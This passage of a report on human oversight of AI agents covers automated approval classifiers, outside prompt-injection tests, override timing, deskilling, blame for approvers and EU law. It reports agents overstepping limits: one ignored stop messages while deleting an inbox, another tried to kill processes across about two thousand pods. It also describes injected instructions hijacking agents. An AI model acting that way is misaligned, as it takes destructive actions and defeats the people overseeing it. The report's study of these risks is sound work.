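The flagging alone could also create a gap between the modes. Suppose each mode had 24 sessions with serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 sessions in auto mode and only 380 with manual approval. The harmful share of flagged sessions would be 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% with manual approval, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. A model's grading also doesn't replace an investigation of what each user wanted. These figures make it unlikely that auto mode is disastrous in practice, but they aren't enough to conclude that it halves the harm.

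### Tests by outsiders

Two outside organisations have tested auto mode by attacking it, both by arrangement with Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is useful because it shows that Anthropic hadn't merely tuned the classifier to attacks it already knew.

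Trajectory Labs tested whether hidden instructions in outside content could hijack an agent into doing irreversible harm. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each:

| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Each of three Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, no check (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Full Access | 19.03% |

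The second row shows that the models resisted nearly every attack without the classifier. That left almost no room for improvement, so the zero for auto mode is weak evidence that the classifier helps. OpenAI's results are the clearest evidence that an automated reviewer helps, since Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded without it.

Running one scenario ten times is less informative than running ten different scenarios. No attack succeeded in the 72 scenarios, but attacks could still work in up to about 4% of similar ones. The July test also excluded the protections built into the two companies' own browser extensions, and both companies' products have changed since then.

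Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to confirm every action. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on hijacking. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

The approvers in *Shall We Approve?* performed very unevenly, so good results for one automated check don't carry over to another. A company that buys an agent with "automated review" needs to ask for that reviewer's miss rate and false block rate, and who measured them.

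### The argument against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow with every degree of control that users give up. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code without limits that people have set in advance. They foresee many harms from such agents and no clear benefit to justify them, and they favour agents that leave people some control.

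Supporters of human approval cite nuclear false alarms. In 1980, American warning computers wrongly indicated that many Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the warning against other systems and found it was false. An automatic response would have left no chance for that check.

An unchecked agent that can access a company's accounts and write its own programs comes close to what they oppose. Claude Code in auto mode is a harder case because it writes and runs code within rules, a classifier's decisions and a limit on repeated blocks, and it returns some cases to the user. A defender could say this isn't full autonomy.

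The defender's better reply is that someone who approves 86% of clearly dangerous commands has control in name only, and that a company that insists on such approval may let more harm through. Approval prompts also lead people to give up more control. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who switch to Full Access mode out of frustration, or who allow every command that begins with "python". An automated reviewer does not tire, so it would provide more control than either of these arrangements.

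But poor review is also a reason to improve review. The people who exposed the false alarm in 1980 had separate evidence to check and a strong reason to check it, whereas a developer answering a bare yes-or-no prompt for the fiftieth time has neither. In their later paper with Passi, Mitchell and Ghosh argue that agents produce work faster than people can judge it. One could respond by replacing the human reviewer, or by slowing the agent down at the few points where a mistake would be serious. People removed from the process altogether may also lose the skill to step in.

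The number of actions an agent takes also matters. Auto mode appeals partly because agents can run for hours unattended, and Anthropic reports that business customers who use it complete about 25% more proposed code changes, though keen users may have adopted it first. A check that misses 11% of bad actions lets through about an eighth as many as a person who misses 86%, so its advantage disappears if the agent takes eight times as many actions. Compared with a careful reviewer who misses only 24%, the advantage disappears once the agent takes a little more than twice as many.

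One classifier also serves many users, so every company that relies on it shares any blind spot it has. A bookkeeper's mistakes affect only one company, and other bookkeepers make different ones. The classifier's developer can fix a blind spot for everyone at once, but only if somebody notices it.

Willison's alternative, limiting what agents can reach, avoids much of this dispute. An agent without access to the main bank account can't empty it, however good or bad the reviewer is. The drawback is upkeep: Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs wider access breaks the isolation. For the kitchenware company, a separate account holding one week's payments might be worth that trouble. Its agent could then be the default for small bills without putting the company's savings at risk.

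The companies that sell these agents don't recommend the default role for everything. OpenAI tells users of dots to review consequential work, because the agents "can still make mistakes". Anthropic still advises people to do their own review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Users have to arrange that review in advance, because auto mode is built not to interrupt them. Auto mode still applies users' own permission rules before its classifier runs, so a team could require the agent to ask before any change to the live database and leave the rest to auto mode.

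## Whether a person can override in time

When an agent acts without asking, people can still override it, but only if the override takes effect before the harm is done. They first have to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide to step in, and give a command.

Suppose the kitchenware company's agent schedules a 4,200-euro payment to a forged account at 2 p.m., and the bank will release the money at 3 p.m. An override might go like this:

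| Step | What happens | Time | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The bookkeeper sees the payment notice | 20 min | She is in a meeting until 3 |
| Understand | She finds that the account number is new | 10 min | The notice shows only the supplier's name and the amount |
| Decide | She phones the supplier, who hasn't changed banks | 15 min | Nobody answers, and she assumes the agent is right |
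| Act | She cancels the payment | 2 min | Only the owner can cancel payments |
| Take effect | The bank removes it from the queue | 5 min | The agent finds the invoice unpaid and schedules it again |

She finishes in 52 minutes, with eight to spare. If she had seen the notice ten minutes later, the money would have gone, although company policy would still describe her as able to stop any payment. If the agent had used an instant transfer, which arrives within seconds, she would have had no chance to stop it. An override fails if any step fails. In the inbox deletion described earlier, Summer Yue noticed the problem, understood it and told the agent to stop, but her messages had no effect.

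The fourth step depends partly on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that users can stop most agents, but that some lack fine-grained controls, so a user may have to halt everything to prevent one action. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task was running.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends that companies measure how long a person takes to acknowledge an alert, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. A person can acknowledge an alert long before they have competent control.

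### Takeover times in cars

In experiments on partly automated driving, mostly in simulators, the car drives itself until it asks the driver to take over. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road.

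Some drivers take far longer than average to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers who were asked to resume control when there was no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers can take their time when nothing is urgent, but a three-second limit would have been too short for many of them.

Drivers also need time to regain good control after they take the wheel. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. Similarly, a bookkeeper might acknowledge an alert in one minute and need another twenty to work out which payments are affected.

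These drivers had a large advantage over her because the car alerted them to take over. An agent that has mistaken a forged invoice for a real one may give no alert, so she has to notice the mistake herself.

### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about automated industrial processes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are often badly prepared to override a machine. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with those that were too difficult or unusual, along with the job of watching the machine in case it fails.

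An operator who takes over needs practised skills and an up-to-date picture of the process. People get both from doing the routine work, which the machine now does. Any failure is likely to be unusual, so the operator needs more skill than before, with less practice.

A person who only monitors an automated system may not notice a problem in time to override it. Bainbridge points out that even motivated people can't keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the controller reaches its limit. And if the company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't easily tell when one of its decisions is wrong.

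The problem may take years to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant learned the work by hand, but their successors may never have done it. The kitchenware company's present bookkeeper has paid thousands of invoices herself. If she leaves after three years of handling only exceptions, her replacement will see the exceptions without having seen the ordinary invoices to compare them with. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need a person least often, may need the most spending on training.

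### Better routine work, worse recovery

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) tested part of this argument by combining 18 experiments. In normal operation, people and machines together performed better when more of the task was automated, and people's workload tended to fall. But with more automation, performance was worse when the automation failed, and people had a poorer grasp of what was going on.

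The losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. An agent that only shows the bookkeeper an invoice next to its order has not reached that point, but a co-pilot that recommends paying the invoice has, even though she approves each payment.

More automation can still reduce overall harm, even if people recover from a smaller share of the mistakes. Suppose an agent that only matches invoices makes 20 serious mistakes a year and the bookkeeper recovers from 80% of them, while an agent that also chooses the payments makes 5 and she recovers from 40%. The first arrangement would leave 4 losses a year and the second would leave 3. But a company that assumed she would still recover from 80% of the mistakes in the second arrangement would expect only one loss. The 18 experiments are a small base of evidence, and all of them are older than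 today's agents.

### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known recent evidence that people lose skill when they work with AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Afterwards, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

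They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the result. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether busier doctors had hurried.

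Two other results call for caution. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. If the AI helps at all, lost skill alone doesn't easily explain that figure, and a change in patients or working conditions may have contributed.

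A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
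|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's rate differed reliably between the first and last periods. A small loss is still possible, particularly because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. A third study, by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, covered 53 doctors over three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. However, ordinary learning over that time could hide some loss.

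The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study, because they measured different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up and had time to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. The Polish situation is the relevant one for overrides, because a bookkeeper whose agent fails was using it until then and doesn't have a few months to recover her old habits before she has to step in.

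### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer." Overseeing an agent requires judgment, attention and knowledge of the work. These abilities weaken because people who use the agent weigh evidence and solve problems themselves less often, and they become less able to catch its next mistake.

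Mitchell and colleagues also describe a "potential" feedback loop that Bainbridge's factories didn't have. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. A tired overseer approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour such plans, which are harder to oversee. For now, this is a prediction about how training could go wrong.

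The evidence for the rest is suggestive. Much of it comes from people who used AI for other work, such as writing essays, or from developers' accounts of their own boredom. The colonoscopy studies come closer to a direct test, but their results conflict. Lost ability is also hard to distinguish from lost attention. A bookkeeper might miss a forged invoice because she has approved 200 good ones that day, which a night's sleep may fix, or because she has forgotten how suppliers normally change their bank details, which sleep won't fix.

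That distinction affects which of the proposed remedies would help:

- **Deliberate pauses.** The overseer records a view before seeing the agent's, or answers a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Merely making people wait didn't help them find rare targets in the experiments described earlier, so the pause should require some thought.
- **Better displays.** The agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all its changes together, so that the person can judge related actions at once.
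- **Breaks and rotation.** People take turns at overseeing, or alternate between work with the agent and work without it. This should help with fatigue.
- **Practice.** People regularly do the underlying task unaided. This is the only one of the four that directly maintains the skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting errors and tracking whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measures. A reviewer whose manager watches review times can leave each request open for a minute without reading it.

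Practice leads to more errors if the agent is more accurate than the person. If the bookkeeper makes 100 of the year's payments by hand, and she gets 2% wrong and the agent 1%, as in the wholesaler example, she would add about one bad payment a year. That is worth accepting if the practice lets her stop one large fraud, but nobody has yet measured how much practice an agent's overseer needs.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The best evidence of such adaptation comes from a company that sells agents. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

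### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, before the company made an automated check the default.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action ran without manual approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (around 750 sessions) |
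| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action before it runs, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene, and rules that require approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

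The figures count against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention, since someone who had walked away couldn't interrupt. But some of the increase would happen even if vigilance stayed the same, because a user without approval prompts has to interrupt to make an objection that could otherwise be made by answering "no". Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. People who found the agent frustrating may have quit before their 750th session, so the two columns don't describe the same group.

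Users also interrupt for a mix of reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Preventing harm was not among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented it.

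Most importantly, a user who interrupts more often may still catch a smaller share of the agent's mistakes. Suppose a new user's agent goes wrong in 10 of every 100 turns, and an experienced user's agent, which does harder work, goes wrong in 20. If the new user interrupts 5 times per 100 turns and the experienced user 9 times, and every interruption catches a mistake, the new user catches 50% of the mistakes and the experienced user 45%.

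Anthropic also reports that its own employees intervened less often over time, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This drop and the more frequent interruptions by experienced customers could both be good signs, so the number of interventions means little without the number of mistakes.

Independent data differ somewhat from Anthropic's. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, a rate that stayed stable over the months of the study. The researchers didn't track individual users as they gained experience, so this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. But the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often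 than users interrupted, whereas Anthropic found the opposite on complex tasks.

In Baumann and colleagues' data, developers objected to the agent's work after about 46% of turns, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it, so most of their corrections came after the agent had finished. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to do anything else. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for 55 minutes or more, and few people would watch one of those from start to finish.

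Correcting an agent's actions afterwards works better for code than for payments or emails. Anthropic similarly says of its own results that software is unusually easy to supervise, and that the shift away from approvals may be slower, or look different, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

The data therefore show that experienced users oversee agents differently, but whether they do it better is still unknown. Researchers could test this by planting harmful actions in the sessions of users who approve actions and users who monitor them, and counting how many each group would have stopped in time.

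### More time and less damage

A company can make overrides more reliable by helping the person respond faster or by giving them more time. Giving them more time is usually the better choice, because it helps even when they are tired or out of practice.

Delays work best when they apply only to actions that nobody can undo. These seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business and developer customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though a model made that judgment. Holding one action in 125 for two hours would not slow most of the agent's work. The hold should count only working hours.

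**A pause button** lets the person stop an action first and investigate afterwards. In the example above, the bookkeeper investigated for 25 minutes before cancelling the payment. If she could suspend it as soon as it looked odd, she would need 27 minutes instead of 52 to stop the payment, and could phone the supplier afterwards. A mistaken pause does little harm, so she doesn't have to be sure before using it. The pause should also hold related payments, or the agent may pay the next forged invoice while she is on the phone.

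**Undo** lets a person override an action after the agent has taken it. If a supplier accepts cancellations until an order ships, the bookkeeper can cancel a mistaken order until then. She can only do so if she notices the mistake, so the company should send her a list of the day's reversible actions before any of them becomes irreversible.

**Limits on rate and scope** reduce the damage while a person is still reacting. Suppose the agent misreads a product recall and starts refunding 40 euros to customers who are owed nothing, one every five seconds. In the 52 minutes it takes the bookkeeper to stop it, 624 refunds go out, worth almost 25,000 euros. If she were twice as fast, the company would still lose about 12,500 euros. A cap of ten refunds an hour would limit the loss to 400 euros even if she took the full 52 minutes. She could raise the cap after Christmas, when many returns are genuine.

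Limits matter most when an agent can do a lot at once. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A person who noticed only when the first jobs disappeared would probably have been too late to save many of the others.

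Developers seem to want such protections. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

The company could run drills with planted bad payments to test whether the bookkeeper can cancel them in time, measuring from the notice to the moment the cancellation takes effect. Suppose five drills take 12, 18, 25, 40 and 95 minutes. The median is 25 minutes, but a 30-minute hold would have been too short in two of the five drills. A two-hour hold would have been long enough for all five.

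The company should run at least one drill while the bookkeeper is away, because her deputy may not have permission to cancel a payment. Another drill should test the emergency stop. The company should then check the bank's records to confirm that the agent stopped, because the agent's own message saying so doesn't prove it.

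## Who is responsible for an approved action

If a bad payment gets past every check, someone has to explain it and put it right. Approval can catch an error before it does harm, and it is also supposed to make a person answerable for the action afterwards.

A gate can catch errors or assign responsibility without doing both. The automated check that blocked 89% of dangerous commands catches errors well, but nobody can discipline it or make it repay a loss. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on 1,000 payments a week is recorded as the approver of each one but may catch very few errors. A complete log of approvals therefore shows who approved each action, but not whether anyone checked it.

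### What a signature assumes

The case for requiring a person's approval is that someone should answer for a consequential action, and software can't. On this view, the person who approved the action should answer for it because they knew about it in advance and could have stopped it.

Holding the approver responsible is fair if they knew enough to judge the action, had time to do so, were free to refuse, and weren't given the job mainly so the company would have someone to blame. The wholesaler's reviewer could fall short on any of these.

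If the approval prompt shows only the supplier's name and the amount, the reviewer has agreed to pay that supplier, but not to send the money to a new account that the prompt left out. Whoever designed the prompt shares the responsibility.

If the reviewer has ten hours a week to review 1,000 payments, each payment gets 36 seconds. A five-minute call to one supplier uses the time for about eight payments.

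A reviewer with a "No" button may still not be free to refuse. If a manager complains about every late payment but never notices the fraud a reviewer stops, the reviewer is penalized each time they refuse and almost never when they approve.

The last condition is the hardest to check, because a company can set someone up to take the blame without meaning to. One test is to imagine that a forged invoice went through even though the reviewer checked it as well as the available time and on-screen information allowed. If the company would still blame the reviewer, the sign-off does more to protect managers from blame than to protect the company's money.

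These conditions also show when an approver deserves blame. If a bookkeeper had the invoice, ten minutes to check it and her employer's support, but approved the payment without looking, she has little excuse.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

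One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the core's uranium melted.

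Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but they chose wrongly because they had the wrong information, and other people's decisions mattered too. Managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor even though a filter had been clogging for weeks. Workers had also followed instructions to save money by taking shortcuts when testing valves, and one valve stayed closed afterwards.

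A bookkeeper who approves a payment from a prompt that omits the account number is in a similar position. She has the authority to stop the payment but lacks the information that would lead her to do so.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the operator had no way to see the fault, and that investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. If that comparison applies to agents, a prompt with a little information could expose an approver to more blame than no prompt. Two accidents are weak evidence for this, and Elish studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

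### When oversight becomes an excuse

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Many rely on a person to correct an algorithm's mistakes, but most research suggests that people can't do this reliably. Green argues that such rules can therefore do harm by reassuring the public that a flawed system is safe to use and by shifting blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it.

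In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed the investigators, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had put the system into use.

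Organisations can also promote an algorithm's accuracy while playing down its role in decisions. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When the public objected, the service called it only a "second opinion" that a person reviews.

The same thing could happen at the wholesaler. Suppose its owner would never let an agent make $50,000 payments alone, but agrees once a person has to approve them. If 1% of these payments are bad, the expected loss is $500 per payment without review, and still $432 with a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the bad ones. The review is worth its cost, but it isn't a good reason to accept a risk the owner had rejected.

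That example also shows a limit of Green's argument, since a poor reviewer can still be useful and a better prompt can make review more effective. Green's evidence comes largely from algorithms that make predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and judging those predictions is a different task from checking a payment.

Green would keep human oversight of government algorithms, but would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using the algorithm. A company could likewise test its reviewer with planted bad payments before relying on the review.

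### If nobody approves

Defenders of approval can reply that without an approver, nobody may be answerable. After a bad payment, the bookkeeper could say the agent made it, the owner could blame the software company, and the software company could point to its terms of service. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't answer to society the way people can. But "human error" usually means the operator's error rather than the designer's.

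The reply is a good reason to keep someone answerable, but that person needn't be the one who approves the action. Whoever gave the agent access to the bank account, set the payment limit and chose how to check its work probably had more time, more information and more freedom to refuse than someone answering the three-hundredth prompt of the week. They may therefore deserve more of the responsibility for a payment than the person who approved it.

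Singapore's guidance for companies takes a similar approach. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, states that organisations and humans remain accountable for what their agents do. It suggests that leaders set the permitted uses and limits, product teams build and test the agent, security teams protect it, and users follow the rules and report problems.

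One of its examples is PwC Singapore, a professional services firm whose agents draft sections of internal reports. Specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it. A separate "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use of the system and for ensuring suitable human oversight. If a specialist misses an error because the job left no time to check, the owner is accountable for that.

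IMDA recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and keeping approval requests short and clear about the risk. For high-risk actions, a company can also require the approver to write down a reason. Reviewers should have the expertise to judge what they approve, and companies should audit their work.

Suggested audit measures include how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. IMDA warns that a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but the rate can also be low because the agent rarely makes mistakes, so a company shouldn't discipline a reviewer on that measure alone.

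### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. An agent that screens job applicants probably is high-risk, while one that pays suppliers probably isn't.

The current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, requires companies that build such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

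- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

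According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, companies that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk.

Together, these rules cover much of what makes it fair to hold an approver responsible. They address the approver's knowledge and power to refuse, and they place the duties on companies rather than on the individual overseer. Neither article mentions time, though "necessary support" could include enough hours to do the job.

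The duty about automation bias is also modest, since it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. Awareness may not help much: in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recruiters and bankers followed a discriminatory adviser as readily as a fair one, despite a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on the builders of AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Mitchell and colleagues object more generally that such rules list what overseers must be able to do without addressing whether they realistically can.

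None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, but the European Union postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect a few days before that date. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

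The rules will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers often replace the model inside an agent, which could bring an existing agent under the rules if a new model counts as a significant change.

### When a score is already a decision

A second European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Article 22 restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions only in certain cases, such as when the person explicitly consents or a contract makes them necessary. A company might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the software produces.

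In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a related argument from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that automatically calculates how likely people are to meet future payments. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because the lenders who received its scores decided independently. According to the National Law Review, the court rejected this and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract.

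The duty to comply therefore falls on the agency as well as the lender, as the lawyer Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The law firm Bristows adds in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The ruling didn't outlaw credit scores, and a German court still had to consider whether a national exemption applied.

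The case was about a score that one company passed to another, so it doesn't settle what happens when an employer uses its own agent. But similar reasoning could apply. Suppose the kitchenware company's agent ranks 200 applicants for Christmas warehouse jobs, and the warehouse manager reads only the top ten applications. The manager has made a decision only about those ten, so the agent has in effect rejected the other 190.

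These rules may change, because the legislative package that includes the AI Act's amendments also proposes changes to the GDPR. Those changes were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What each role would need

Article 14 doesn't mention fallbacks, co-pilots or defaults, so applying it to them is a matter of interpretation and not settled law. For the agent that screens warehouse applicants, a cautious reading might look like this:

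| Ability | Agent as fallback | Agent as co-pilot | Agent as default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | A trained deputy watches while the manager is away | The manager sees the application beside each recommendation | The manager regularly checks a sample of ordinary decisions |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The manager rechecks some of the agent's work on return | The manager records a view before seeing the agent's | The company plants errors among the ordinary decisions |
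| Interpret the output | The log makes sense to someone who wasn't there | Each recommendation cites facts in the application | Every rejection has a reason that the manager can check |
| Override or reverse | Rejections wait for the manager or the deputy | Refusing a recommendation is as easy as accepting it | Rejection letters wait a few days before they go out |
| Stop safely | The deputy can use the stop control | A stop leaves unfinished applications pending | A stop also holds letters already in the queue |

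Article 14 singles out systems that give people information or recommendations as a particular concern for automation bias. That includes the co-pilot, which looks like the easiest role to justify because a person decides each consequential step. A manager who accepts every recommendation without reading the application may have all the required powers without using them.

Article 14 requires oversight while the system is in use, but a fallback agent is used when its usual overseer is absent. The company would need a deputy with the same training and authority, or it could limit the agent to holding actions, such as confirming that an application has arrived. IMDA's guidance similarly recommends blocking actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable.

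Article 14 doesn't appear to rule out the default role. But the overseer must be able to override the output "in any particular situation". Showing the manager only the exceptions would therefore be risky, because the manager can't reverse an ordinary rejection they never see.

A default agent could meet Article 14 of the EU AI Act and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR. If it rejected applicants without any real human involvement, the company would need one of Article 22's exceptions. A stop button and a monthly check of sampled decisions would not count as human involvement in a rejection that nobody had read.

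## Moving an action from one role to another

A company rarely knows at first which role suits an action. A cautious company starts with the agent as co-pilot, sees how it performs, and drops the approvals that prove unnecessary. This approach is called graduated autonomy.

The human oversight principle in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends that people make decisions at set points, because they can't approve every step when agents carry out long chains of actions. These points should be chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. If an agent proves reliable, approval requirements can be relaxed, so that its extra autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Developers are supposed to base this decision on data about the agent's performance, but the principle doesn't specify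 how much data is enough.

### What counts as earning it

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends a separate, written decision for each type of task. In its example, a team lets an agent install small updates to third-party software without approval, but a person must approve the plan for any change to the login system. After a quarter in which the updates caused no incident, the team loosens the rules for them. It keeps the rule for login changes because two of them raised serious questions in that time.

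Deciding by type of task is sensible, but "a quarter without incident" is weak evidence without the number of updates. Even after 40 updates without incident, the true failure rate could still be about 7%.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a more formal rule. The agent can move up one level in a skill if people correct its work less often than they did three review periods earlier and the correction rate is below a fixed limit. If there is a reliable automatic measure of quality, enough of the work must also pass it. A person must then authorise the move.

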